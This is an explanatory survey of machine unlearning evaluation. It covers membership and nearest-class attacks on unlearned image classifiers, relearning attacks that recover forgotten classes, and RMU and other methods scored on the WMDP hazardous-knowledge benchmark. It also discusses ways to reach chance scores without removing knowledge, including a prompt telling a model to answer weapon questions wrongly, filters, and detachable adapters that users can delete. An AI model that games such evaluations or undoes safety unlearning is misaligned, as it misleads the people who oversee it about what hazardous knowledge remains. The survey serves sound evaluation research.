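An unlearned model can match a retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten images exactly and still produce very different outputs on individual images. Georgiev, Park and colleagues point out that each example has its own target, the loss a retrained model would be expected to have on it. They call the difficulty of unlearning without knowing these targets the "missing targets problem".

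Suppose the original model has a loss of 0.01 on each of two photographs to be forgotten, one of an ordinary cat and one of a cat in a costume. A retrained model would have a loss of 0.05 on the ordinary cat and 2 on the costumed one. If unlearning raises both losses by about 0.04 a round, the ordinary cat reaches its target after one round, when the costumed cat has hardly been forgotten. The costumed cat reaches its target after about 50 rounds, but by then the loss on the ordinary cat is also about 2, far higher than it would be for a model that had never seen the photograph. At any point in between, both losses miss their targets.

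Real examples move toward their targets at different speeds, but a single stopping time would suit them all only if each speed happened to fit its target. Georgiev and colleagues show that, under SCRUB, different examples come closest to the retrained model at different times, and many then match it less closely as the method continues. They conclude that no single stopping time works well for all examples. *Inexact Unlearning* reports the same variation in speed and tests a simple way of stopping at different times for different examples, but this did not improve privacy.

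The usual methods are also based on the assumption that loss should rise on the forget set and stay the same on the retain set, which can be wrong. Georgiev and colleagues note that a retrained model can do as well as before on a forgotten example if similar ones remain, as with a sentence from a Harry Potter novel that could have come from any other book. It can also do worse on a retained example if the most similar examples were deleted. If a company deletes nine of ten pictures of a rare bird, a retrained model will probably be less sure of the tenth. SCRUB's first term, which keeps outputs on the retain set close to the original model's, would then give the model the wrong target for that picture too.

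The method that these researchers propose, datamodel matching, estimates the missing targets before any unlearning begins. It relies on datamodels, which are simple formulas that predict a model's output on one example from the list of examples it trained on. To fit them, one trains many models on random subsets of the data and records each model's output on the example x. A linear regression then estimates how much each training example i adds to that output:

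predicted output on x = b(x) + Σ βᵢ(x), summed over the examples i in the training data

The predicted output after retraining is the same sum without the forget set. For example, if the original model favours the correct label for a photograph by a margin of 6, and the regression attributes 2.5 of this to the photograph itself and 0.5 to other pictures in the forget set, the target is 6 − 2.5 − 0.5 = 3. Datamodel matching computes these targets for examples from both the forget set and the retain set, then fine-tunes the original model until its outputs match them.

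This gives unlearning a specific target to move toward, rather than only something to move away from, so stopping at the right moment matters much less. It requires training a large number of models first, although the same regression can serve for later deletion requests. The accuracy of the targets also depends on the assumption that the effects of training examples add up. This assumption can fail for near-duplicates, because removing either one may have little effect while the other remains, but removing both may have a large effect.

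### Attacks on individual images

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so an attack that treats all images alike may miss them. Suppose models that never saw the photograph in question give the correct label a probability of 0.97 for the ordinary cat and 0.30 for the costumed cat. After unlearning, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.47. The average is 0.635 in both cases, but comparing each photograph with its own expected probability shows that the model is too unsure of the ordinary cat and too sure of the costumed one.

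*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* describes an attack of this kind, U-LiRA, which adapts an earlier membership inference attack to unlearning. The researchers trained 256 ResNet-18 models on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set. They ran unlearning on each model with 40 different forget sets of 200 images of one class, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. They used half of these models to prepare the attack and the other half as its targets.

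For each image of that class, the attacker collects 128 models that have unlearned it and 128 that never trained on it. In every model she takes the probability p of the correct label and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads the values out into something close to a bell curve. She fits one normal distribution to the values from the unlearning models and another to the values from the models that never saw the image. When she attacks a new model and observes the value o, she calculates

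P(forgotten) = N(o; μ₁, σ₁²) / [ N(o; μ₁, σ₁²) + N(o; μ₀, σ₀²) ]

where the subscript 1 stands for unlearned, 0 stands for never seen, and N is the height of the normal curve at o. If the result is above one half, she calls the image forgotten.

Before any unlearning, both U-LiRA and the usual attack, which fits a single classifier to all images, were right more than 85% of the time. The usual attack's accuracy fell below 60% against SCRUB and another leading method, which drives many of the model's weights towards zero, while U-LiRA's stayed above 70%. Every unlearned model tested had met its method's own criterion for success. The researchers found a similar difference between the attacks on a language model, PaLM 2.

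A figure above 70% shows that the unlearned and retrained models differ, whatever the overall forget accuracy is. It doesn't show that an ordinary user of the model could find out who asked for deletion, because this attacker knows the training procedure and the unlearning method and can train models on similar data. The classifiers were also easy to attack. They were trained on half the data, without the usual random alterations to the images, and got only 73% of test images right. Kurmanji and colleagues note that training without such alterations makes a model overfit and leak more about its training data.

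In the same experiments, unlearning with either of the two methods reduced privacy for people who had not requested deletion. For over half of the retained training images, the attack revealed more after unlearning than before. A developer who checks only the forget set would not notice this.

Fan and colleagues found that two models with nearly the same accuracy on forgotten images can differ greatly under a simple membership attack. They tested SalUn, a method that assigns random labels to the forgotten images and changes only part of the network. On the worst-case forget set, the SalUn model misclassified 0.96% of the images and the retrained model misclassified none. Yet their membership classifier labelled 96% of those images as new to the SalUn model and none as new to the retrained one, probably because the random labels made the SalUn model much less confident without changing its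 answers. By that classifier alone, SalUn would seem to have forgotten far more thoroughly than retraining, which is why the researchers say that such methods give a false sense of success.

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* introduces an attack framework, RULI, that concentrates on the examples most vulnerable to exposure. Most images in a random forget set are ordinary ones on which original, unlearned and retrained models hardly differ, so including them lowers the attacker's average success. RULI also reports the share of forgotten examples the attacker identifies when she may wrongly flag only 1% of unseen examples as forgotten, a limit at which guessing would identify 1%. Against a method based on gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its loss on the forget set, RULI identified at least 20% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It identified up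 to 54% of the seven-token sequences from Wikipedia text that a language model had unlearned.

An attack's average accuracy hides this kind of exposure. An attacker who flags 20 of 100 forgotten images and 1 of 100 new ones is right about 119 of the 200, or 59.5%. The usual attack had about the same accuracy against the leading methods, and a developer might consider that close enough to guessing. But 20 of the 21 flagged images were in the forget set, so the people in those pictures have very little protection.

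RULI also tests privacy and efficacy separately, which most evaluations merge. Its privacy test measures whether someone who sees only the unlearned model can tell a forgotten example from one that was never in the training data. Its efficacy test checks whether an output can be identified as coming from an unlearned model or a retrained one, and is meant for the developer, who can build both. Most methods did not come close to retraining on the efficacy test. Both tests require training extra models on known data, which a laboratory can do for CIFAR-10 but could hardly do for a large language model.

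## Experiments on forgetting a whole class, where the retrained model scores zero

A retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten images is hard to determine for random or unusual forget sets, but for a whole class we know it is zero without having to retrain. Training on the other classes only ever lowers the score for the missing label, so the retrained model never predicts it. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, retrained four kinds of image classifier without one of their classes. All four had exactly zero accuracy on the missing class, on both training images and new ones.

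Zero is therefore the right target for forget accuracy here, and many unlearning methods reach it or come close. But a classifier that can't predict "cat" must still assign a picture of a cat to some other class, and an unlearned model often assigns it to a different class than a retrained model does.

### Which labels the retrained model gives instead

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without automobiles, and it classified most automobiles as trucks. When they left out each of the other classes in turn, the retrained model again mistook the missing class mostly for a few similar ones. In *Deep Unlearning* (2023), a VGG11 network retrained without cats labelled many of them as dogs. Zhou and colleagues show the same effect in image segmentation, where a model labels every region of a picture. Their model,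 retrained without dogs, labels a dog as a cat or a cow rather than as background.

Suppose a classifier has to forget cats and is given a picture of one. The table gives invented probabilities for the original model, a retrained model, and an unlearned model that assigns equal probability to each of the nine remaining classes.

| Label | Original model | Retrained model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|---|
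| Cat | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dog | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Deer | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Frog | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| The other six together | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.67 |

Neither the retrained nor the unlearned model labels any cat correctly, so both have a forget accuracy of zero. But anyone who can see their output probabilities can tell the two models apart using a few pictures.

### The nearest-class attack

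Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues turn this difference into a class membership inference attack (CMIA), which measures how many pictures of the forgotten class pass for pictures of the class most like it. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny calls the same attack MIA-NN, for "nearest neighbor", in the doctoral thesis *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025).

If the forgotten class is automobiles, the attacker first has to find the nearest remaining class. She trains several models without automobiles (three in the main experiments). To test trucks, she runs test images of the nine remaining classes through a retrained model and records the raw "truck" score for each image. She then fits a simple classifier that separates trucks from the other classes by this score alone, which amounts to choosing a cut-off. Next she applies the cut-off to images of automobiles and counts how many pass as trucks.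 She repeats this for the other eight classes, averages over the retrained models, and picks the class with the highest pass rate.

The attacker can now test a model of unknown origin. She sets a new cut-off for trucks from that model's scores, again leaving out automobiles, and counts how many automobiles pass it. If 90% pass in the retrained models and only 10% in this one, she concludes that the model was once trained on automobiles and later unlearned them. In a face recogniser with one class per person, the same test could reveal that somebody had asked for deletion, if the attacker has photographs of that person.

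The researchers call the pass rate "CMIA accuracy", but it is not the attacker's success rate, so 50% has no special meaning. The best result for an unlearned model is the retrained models' pass rate. The table shows pass rates for ResNet-18 classifiers.

| Model | MNIST: eights that pass as threes | CIFAR-10: automobiles that pass as trucks | CIFAR-100: beavers that pass as shrews |
|---|---|---|---|
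| Retrained | 74.6% | 90.1% | 74.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 58.7% | 76.7% | 56.8% |
| Random labels | 46.1% | 35.2% | 11.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 19.3% | 17.1% | 14.4% |
| SCRUB | 8.1% | 9.7% | 7.5% |
| SalUn | 7.4% | 6.5% | 6.5% |

The gap persists when averaged over all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The pass rate was 95.3% for retrained models, 10.2% for SCRUB and 9.6% for SalUn, although both methods had brought forget accuracy to zero. An ordinary membership inference attack can fail to detect this gap. A method that prunes the network's weights got the same score as retraining under that attack and had a forget accuracy of 0.9%, but its pass rate was only 14.2%.

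Of the ten existing methods compared, fine-tuning on the retain set came closest to retraining. It never trains on the forgotten images, so the model isn't pushed away from predicting the classes they resemble, whereas training on random labels teaches it to label automobiles "frog" as readily as "truck". SCRUB may do badly because its objective rewards moving away from the original model's whole output, including the small probability it gave to "truck". However, fine-tuning reduced accuracy on the remaining CIFAR-10 classes to 85.6%, compared with 94.8% for the retrained models.

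A model that never saw the class does not give a uniform output, so these results count against the intuition that a model that has forgotten something should look undecided. Similarly, a language model that gives all the options in a test nearly equal probability may not resemble a model that never saw the material.

### Redistributing the forgotten class's probability

Since the outputs give the unlearned model away, one remedy is to train it towards the outputs that a retrained model would give. This is known as output distribution reweighting. The simplest version takes the original model's output for a picture x, sets the forgotten class f to zero and scales up the other probabilities until they add up to 1:

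p̃(y | x) = p(y | x) / (1 − p(f | x))

In the cat example, "dog" rises from 0.04 to 0.40, while "deer" and "frog" rise to 0.20 each. DELETE, the method of Zhou and colleagues, trains the model towards this target. It needs only the forget set. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy on new images of the remaining classes was within 0.2 points of the retrained model's.

But 0.40 is still far below the retrained model's 0.80. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found the same shortfall in real classifiers that had to forget automobiles or frogs. A likely reason is that the original model had learned to tell cats from dogs in particular, so it gives "dog" less probability than a model without that training would. They therefore tilt the rescaled probabilities towards similar classes:

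q(y | x) = p̃(y | x) × exp(β s_y) / Σ p̃(j | x) × exp(β s_j), summed over the remaining classes j

Here s_y is the similarity between class y and the forgotten class, and β sets the strength of the tilt. When β is zero, the formula gives the plain rescaled probabilities. If the tilt weights "dog" four times as heavily as every other class, the probability of "dog" in the example becomes 1.6/2.2, or 0.73. The actual weights were much closer to equal. For automobiles, "truck" received 0.15 of the total weight, compared with 0.11 under equal weights.

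The similarities come from the original model's last layer, which has a list of weights for each class, so computing them doesn't require a retrained model. Each class gets one similarity score, which is used for all forgotten pictures. When the researchers computed separate scores for every picture, the pass rate for automobiles fell from 82.1% to 65.6%, further from the retrained model's 90.1%. They attribute this to retrained models moving nearly all of a missing class towards the same few neighbouring classes.

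They also prove that a moderate tilt helps if retrained models favour similar classes more than plain rescaling would. Any β above zero and up to slightly past the best-fitting value then brings the target closer to the retrained model's output in KL divergence. Finding the best value would take a retrained model, so they used β = 10 throughout.

TREW (Tilted REWeighting) fine-tunes the original model on these targets for the forgotten images and on the true labels for the retain set. After this fine-tuning, 83.6% of automobiles passed as trucks and 71.4% of beavers as shrews. Both results were much closer to retraining than those of any existing method in the comparison. The average over all ten CIFAR-10 classes was 95.8%, almost the same as for retrained models, and accuracy on the remaining classes was 94.3%, half a point below that of retrained models.

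A separate series of runs on automobiles shows what a stronger tilt costs.

| Model | Accuracy on the remaining classes | Automobiles that pass as trucks |
|---|---|---|
| TREW, β = 0 | 94.4% | 47.2% |
| TREW, β = 5 | 94.4% | 76.1% |
| TREW, β = 10 | 94.3% | 82.1% |
| TREW, β = 15 | 93.8% | 87.8% |
| TREW, β = 20 | 77.7% | 98.6% |
| Retrained | 94.6% | 90.1% |

The researchers treat a higher pass rate as better and call the model with β = 20 the most robust. This is wrong by their own standard of closeness to retraining, because its 98.6% pass rate is about as far above the retrained model's 90% as 82.1% is below it. An attacker who knows to expect 90% could notice either difference. The model with β = 15 is the closest match, but a developer without a retrained model could not know that.

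TREW takes ten passes through the data, compared with 101 to 201 for training from scratch, and a variant that updates only two randomly chosen layers is faster still. Unlike DELETE, TREW needs the retain set, and its errors build up when classes are forgotten one after another. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the remaining classes fell from 77.1% after one class was forgotten to 72.6% after ten, and the average pass rate fell from 96.3% to 87.1%.

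TREW also does not make the unlearned model indistinguishable from a retrained one. U-LiRA, the stronger attack, compares a model's outputs with those of other unlearned and retrained models. It was right 71.1% of the time against TREW, 67.7% against the two-layer variant and 71.9% against SCRUB, so TREW's large advantage over SCRUB on the nearest-class attack almost disappears. The claimed 19% improvement on U-LiRA refers to the two-layer variant, which reduces the attack's accuracy above 50% from SCRUB's 21.9 points to 17.7. These figures are rough because the researchers used only three unlearned and three retrained models.

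### Similar outputs and remaining knowledge

An attacker using the nearest-class attack needs at least one retrained model for comparison, because the right pass rate depends on the class. A pass rate of 75% would be right for beavers but far too low for automobiles. One retrained model may be enough, since the pass rates of the three trained without automobiles differed by only about a percentage point. The attacker doesn't need the developer's data to train it. In another experiment, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained the original model on one part of the CIFAR-10 training set and a single reference model on the rest, without automobiles. The reference model's pass rate was 83.1%, and SCRUB's was 9.4%.

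Even with a good reference, the attack tests only whether the outputs look like a retrained model's. An engineer could defeat it without making the original model forget anything, by adding a rule that gives "truck" the score for "automobile" whenever the model recognises an automobile.

Conversely, a model can fail the attack without retaining more than a retrained model does. *Source-Free Class Relearning* measures how easily a forgotten class, such as cats, can be recovered without real images. The auditor generates random vectors in place of the features that a network computes from an image, and runs them through the network's last layer. Vectors that the layer confidently assigns to a remaining class keep that label, and those it classifies with the least confidence get the label of the forgotten class. The auditor then retrains only the last layer on these vectors. If the network's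 features still separate cats from other animals, the network may start to recognise real cats again.

On CIFAR-10, DELETE, SCRUB and retraining all had a forget accuracy of zero before this procedure. Afterwards, the average over the ten classes was 95.2% for DELETE, 33.2% for SCRUB and 32.7% for the retrained models. SCRUB was thus about as hard to reverse as retraining, even though it does badly on the nearest-class attack, while a new last layer brought back almost everything DELETE had removed. The two sets of experiments used separately tuned versions of SCRUB, so the comparison is loose. The ranking also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, accuracy returned to 75.0% for SCRUB, 61.4% for DELETE and 46.7% for the retrained models.

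*Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) suggests why a class can come back so easily. In its experiments, pictures of the forgotten class still formed a cluster in the network's features, although the model no longer gave any of them that label. The paper's relearning attack uses a few real pictures to locate this cluster. When *Source-Free Class Relearning* ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with five pictures, average accuracy rose to 76% for DELETE but only 11% for the retrained models.

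The retrained models had never seen the missing class, yet the procedure that uses no real images raised their accuracy on it to 54% for one CIFAR-10 class and 80% for one CIFAR-100 class. Features learned from other classes can therefore allow some recovery even after perfect forgetting, so only recovery beyond the retrained model's is evidence that a model retains something from the forgotten images.

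## Published WMDP scores and the ways a model can reach chance

When a classifier forgets a whole class, the target accuracy on that class is zero by definition. WMDP has no built-in target, and Li and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark, did not set one. They wanted unlearning to lower accuracy on WMDP without changing scores on MMLU or on MT-Bench, which rates multi-turn conversation. They reasoned that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, whereas a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. The first inference is weaker, because a model can score low in several ways without losing any hazardous knowledge.

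### How RMU disturbs a model's activations

The method that Li and colleagues proposed, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes for every token and passes to the next layer. They first draw a random direction u, a list of numbers scaled to length 1, and keep it fixed. For a hazardous text of L tokens, they then calculate

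forget loss = (1/L) × Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

where h(t) is the activation for token t at one chosen layer and c is a number that sets how large the new activations should be. For harmless text, they calculate

retain loss = (1/L) × Σ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

where h₀(t) is the original model's activation for the same token. Training minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, and changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

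Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10. The target for every hazardous token would then be (6, 8). If one token originally had the activation (2, −1) and another (−1, 3), training would pull both towards (6, 8). Later layers could no longer distinguish the two tokens once both reached that point. The point would also be further from zero than anything those layers normally receive, and Li and colleagues found that such large activations are hard for later layers to process.

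RMU doesn't change the later layers, so anything they had stored about pathogens is still there. RMU meets its training objective if the model can no longer use its knowledge when it reads hazardous text, whether that knowledge has been suppressed or removed.

Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as the harmless text. They had also collected texts on neighbouring subjects, such as general biology, but RMU worked better without them because training on them tended to restore the forgotten knowledge. As a result, the training does little to protect knowledge close to the hazardous topics.

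### Scores from 2024 and 2026

Li and colleagues tested RMU on Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model from 2023 that researchers still use for comparisons. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses it, and proposes a method called UUE and a variant, UUE-L, that needs less compute. The method inserts small modules, called adapters, into the model's middle layers. The adapters push activations on hazardous text towards the opposite of activations that would reinforce the original text. To protect other abilities, the method allows changes only in directions that activations on harmless text hardly use.

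| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Li and colleagues | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| RMU, Li and colleagues | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| Original, Wang and colleagues | 64.5% | 44.5% | 60.8% |
| RMU, Wang and colleagues | 40.9% | 30.4% | 42.4% |
| NPO, Wang and colleagues | 48.2% | 34.1% | 44.0% |
| UUE-L, Wang and colleagues | 35.8% | 33.1% | 49.3% |
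| ME+GD, Wang and colleagues | 26.4% | 27.3% | 32.2% |
| Gradient ascent, Wang and colleagues | 24.7% | 24.3% | 24.3% |

Li and colleagues describe RMU's results as near random accuracy. This is roughly right, but 31.2% on 1,273 biology questions is about five standard errors above the 25% chance level, so the model was not simply guessing. On Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model, biology accuracy after RMU was 34.0%. Later methods had still not reached chance without damaging general performance by 2026. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, every method that reached chance on WMDP also lost most of its score on MMLU.

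MMLU falls by one point in the first set of RMU results and by 18 in the second, possibly because Wang and colleagues concentrated on MMLU subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) lists the original RMU scores for four such subjects. Virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9% and computer security from 65% to 45%, while college biology lost five points and college computer science lost one. The average of the four fell from 58.9% to 45.8%, a drop close to the one Wang and colleagues measured. An MMLU average over all subjects can therefore stay almost the same when virology has fallen to chance.

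Some published figures also conflict. For Yi-34B, both papers give the RMU model 29.0% on cybersecurity and 70.6% on MMLU, but its biology score is 30.7% in the first and 51.2% in the second. Wang and colleagues report 45.2% for UUE on the biology test, so whether UUE beats RMU on it depends on which RMU score is right.

Li and colleagues also tested two models on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to release. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, before and after unlearning. This suggests that WMDP is a reasonable stand-in for more dangerous questions in the same format, but a model that merely suppresses its answers on the topic would show the same pattern.

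### Two conventions for scores at or below 25%

Wang and colleagues write that an ideal unlearned model would score about 25% on WMDP, the level of random guessing, and Gu and colleagues also hope for a score near that level. Other researchers, such as Koh and colleagues, treat a lower score as better and name no floor. Li and colleagues and Thaker and colleagues mark the WMDP columns of their tables with a downward arrow. Wang and colleagues do the same in their main WMDP table, even though their text gives 25% as the ideal.

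The conventions rank models the same way as long as every model scores above 25%, but they can produce different rankings when a model scores below that. Suppose three models score 31%, 25% and 18% on biology and do equally well on MMLU. If lower is better, the model at 18% ranks first. If 25% is ideal, it ranks last, because it is seven points from the target and the model at 31% is only six points away.

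The first convention rewards a model for avoiding right answers, although a model can only avoid them consistently if it has information about which answers are right. The second convention removes this incentive, but it treats a model that scores 31% as a partial failure even if the extra six points come from permitted knowledge or from hints in the options. As a compromise, researchers could count every score below 25% as 25%. That would also remove the incentive, but it would hide the low scores that should prompt an investigation.

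Some published scores fall below chance. On Llama-3-8B, Wang and colleagues report cybersecurity scores of 22.9% for UUE and 28.3% for RMU, and treat the lower score as better. About 95% of random guessers would score between 23.1% and 26.9% on those 1,987 questions, so 22.9% is only slightly unusual for a guesser. UUE's score is also closer to the 25% expected from guessing, so UUE ranks above RMU whether the better score is the lower one or the one nearer chance.

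The choice of target matters much more on TOFU, a dataset of questions about invented authors, because researchers can train a reference model that has never seen the forgotten answers. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question about the forgotten authors and scored the most revealing one. With 128 samples per question, the reference model got a leakage score of 0.622, because a model that guesses often enough will sometimes be right. Their own method, RULE, scored 0.041, which they present as near-zero leakage. If the target is the reference model's score, RULE over-forgets by a wide margin.

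Averaging scores can hide a missed target under either convention. Wang and colleagues report the biology and cybersecurity scores separately and also give their mean. A model that scored 32% on biology and 18% on cybersecurity would have a mean of 25%, although neither score is typical of guessing.

### General damage

Gradient ascent, which increases the model's loss on the hazardous text, needs no harmless text. That loss has no upper limit, so the damage can spread to the model's other abilities. In the table above, gradient ascent brought Zephyr-7B to within one percentage point of 25% on both WMDP subjects and on MMLU. Wang and colleagues got the same result with the smaller Phi-1.5B, whose MMLU score fell from 43.9% to 24.6%. They conclude that a low WMDP score alone does not show selective forgetting.

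Intermediate cases are harder to judge, partly because a score of 25% already contains nothing but guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly on the others. Its accuracy is then

a = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (4a − 1)/3

By this formula, Zephyr-7B's 63.7% on biology gives k = 52%, and its 31.2% after RMU gives k = 8%, about 16% of the original. The next table applies the same calculation to several methods. A selective method should have low figures in the first two columns and a high one in the last.

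| Zephyr-7B | Share of k left, biology | Share of k left, cybersecurity | Share of k left, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, Li and colleagues | 16% | 17% | 97% |
| SSD, Li and colleagues | 65% | 53% | 47% |
| RMU, Wang and colleagues | 40% | 28% | 49% |
| NPO, Wang and colleagues | 59% | 47% | 53% |
| UUE-L, Wang and colleagues | 27% | 42% | 68% |
| ME+GD, Wang and colleagues | 4% | 12% | 20% |

SSD, an older method that Li and colleagues included for comparison, lowered the biology score by 13.5 points, but it removed a larger share of what the model knew on MMLU than on either WMDP subject, so its effect looks like general damage. The version of NPO that Wang and colleagues ran was hardly more selective. The formula is crude because it assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. The MMLU figures from the two papers also probably cover different subjects. RMU's 97% in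 the first row would drop to about 61% if it covered only the four neighbouring subjects.

MMLU can also miss damage that a user would notice at once. When Li and colleagues applied SCRUB to Zephyr-7B, MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 51.2%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 7.33 to 1.43. The model evidently still favoured the right letter on many questions even though it could no longer hold a conversation. WMDP can miss such a breakdown too, because it also compares only the probabilities of four letters.

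### Refusals and gibberish behind a forced choice

Suppose a model has learned to begin every reply about viruses with "Sorry" and gives that word a probability of 0.999. The letters A to D share part of the remainder, perhaps 0.0002 for one and 0.0001 for each of the others. The standard WMDP procedure compares only these four probabilities, so if training has scrambled their order, the score will be about 25%. The same happens if the model's most likely reply is nonsense. The score therefore can't be used to distinguish a model that guesses from one that would refuse or produce nonsense if it could reply freely.

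Reisizadeh and colleagues tested this by adding a fifth option, E, which read "Sorry, I don't know the answer". They used a version of Zephyr-7B unlearned with NPO (negative preference optimisation), which trains a model to treat the hazardous text as an undesirable response. With four options, this model scored 26% on the biology questions, about the 25% expected from guessing. With five, it picked E in over 90% of cases, so its accuracy could have been at most 10%, well below the 20% expected from guessing.

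Reisizadeh and colleagues interpret this result as over-forgetting, meaning forgetting so aggressive that the model can no longer select an answer properly, rather than as a refusal or an admission of ignorance. Their main evidence is that the model produced gibberish when they removed the options and let it write freely. A model that had learned to decline, or that simply lacked the facts, should have been able to write a sentence saying so.

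The model might also choose E because it is the last option, whatever its text. Researchers could test this by moving the sentence to position A or by replacing it with an irrelevant option. Asking MMLU questions in the same five-option format would show whether the model avoids answering only on hazardous subjects.

The same paper contains another clue that the NPO model was not guessing in the ordinary sense. Its leakage measure is

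leak@k = E[ max(S₁, …, S_k) ]

where S₁ to S_k are the scores of k sampled answers to the same question. On a multiple-choice test, each S is 1 for the right option and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who guesses afresh each time would be right at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.75^k, which is 44% for two tries and 90% for eight. The NPO model stayed at 26% however many answers the researchers sampled, up to 128. On about three-quarters of the questions it thus never chose the right option, most likely because it chose the same wrong one every time.

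For the model unlearned with RMU, accuracy rose with the number of samples when sampling was highly random. This is weak evidence of retained knowledge, since a guesser's score would rise too. In a more informative test, the researchers had a second language model compare freely written answers with the correct option. Drawing more samples revealed more knowledge in the RMU model but none in the NPO model.

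The same method can produce very different scores. Wang and colleagues also applied NPO to Zephyr-7B, and their version scored 48.2% on biology, compared with the 26% for NPO above. The developer chooses how hard to train against the hazardous text, and harder training can push a model from the higher score to the lower one by breaking its ability to answer.

### A constant answer letter

A damaged model may answer every question with the same letter, and its score then depends only on how often that letter is correct. If A is correct for 22% of the questions and D for 28%, two equally damaged models could score 22% and 28%. A researcher who prefers lower scores would choose the first and might report a six-point improvement.

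Gradient ascent's scores on Zephyr-7B, all between 24% and 25%, could equally come from a model that always picks the same letter or from one that varies its guesses. Counting how often the model picks each letter would show which. If it answers A on 1,240 of the 1,273 biology questions, its accuracy is uninformative, whereas a roughly even spread at least rules out a constant letter. Shuffling the options is another way to check, and it also works for scores below chance.

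A model that gives the same letter for every question may still have the knowledge. It may have lost only the ability to match an answer to its letter, and it might still write the answer out when asked without options.

### Filters and prompts around an unchanged model

Thaker and colleagues lowered WMDP scores without any training. Their simplest method put one sentence before every question: "If the query can be used to create a weapon, answer incorrectly." They also built a filter from a second language model, LLaMA-2-7B. The filter first checks whether a question concerns subjects such as biology or computer science and, if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If a question fails the second check, the filter prompts the main model to give a random incorrect answer. All other questions go through unchanged.

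| | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 63.7% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 58.1% |
| Prompt | 48.7% | 39.8% | 39.0% | 46.1% |
| Filter | 47.5% | 37.4% | 35.3% | 56.6% |
| SSD | 50.2% | 35.0% | 33.8% | 40.7% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 45.8% | 57.1% |

Neither guardrail (the researchers' term for such methods) brings biology accuracy close to chance. Both do about as well as SSD, which changes the weights, and the filter preserves far more of the MMLU score than SSD does. The filter also preserves accuracy on neighbouring subjects that RMU harms, such as virology, where the score is 48.2% with the filter and 25.9% with RMU. RMU leaves the chemistry score unchanged because Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry.

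These scores can be used to estimate the share of questions the filter flagged. If the main model always answered wrongly when told to, and the flagged questions were no harder than the rest, the filter must have flagged about a quarter of the biology questions. If the model picked at random instead, the filter must have flagged about 42%. The filter may also have flagged more than this, with the model ignoring the instruction on some of the flagged questions.

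The same arithmetic shows how a filter could reach the chance target of 25%. If it caught 61% of the biology questions and the model answered all of those wrongly, overall accuracy would be 0.39 × 63.7%, or about 25%. The model would answer the other 39% as well as before. A better filter that caught every question and returned a random letter would also score 25%, without changing any weights or the MMLU score. If it always returned a wrong answer, the score would be zero, the best possible result if lower scores count as better.

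Thaker and colleagues do not present this as cheating, and they recommend guardrails as a baseline that new methods should beat. They also ask for measurements that can distinguish a guardrail from a change in the weights. They assume that people can reach the model only through a company's interface and ask ordinary questions without trying to break the safeguards. For such users, only the output matters, so a filter may protect as well as retraining does. This assumption fails when a developer releases the weights, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

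UUE falls somewhere in between. Wang and colleagues freeze all the original weights and store the whole change in the adapters. They count this as an advantage because removing an adapter restores the layer's original behaviour. But if a developer releases the model with detachable adapters, a user can undo the unlearning by deleting them. The fall in Zephyr-7B's biology score from 64.5% to about 36% cannot be evidence that knowledge was removed from the original weights, because those weights did not change.

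### Training towards equal probabilities

DF-MCQ, an unlearning method from 2025, trains a model directly towards what a guesser's answers are supposed to look like. It uses multiple-choice questions about the material to be forgotten, in its case facts about particular people, and adjusts the model until every option is about equally probable. For four options with probabilities p₁ to p₄, the KL divergence between an even split and the model's output is

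−log 4 − ¼ × Σ log pᵢ

which is zero only when every option has a probability of 0.25.

The argument for calling this removal is that a model with no preference among the options has no false answer to repeat, and its uncertainty resembles that of someone who never learned the fact. Training a model on false or irrelevant answers adds new information but may leave the old information in place, which amounts to obfuscation. If a model with no preference also begins to decline open questions about the same person, that suggests its uncertainty extends beyond the multiple-choice format.

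However, a model can learn to assign equal probabilities when it recognises a certain kind of question. It may still identify the person and retrieve the fact, then spread its probability evenly because training rewarded it for doing so. A model that has never seen the material won't necessarily assign equal probabilities either, as the class-forgetting experiments showed. A language model with no specialist knowledge may give a higher probability to whichever option sounds most plausible.

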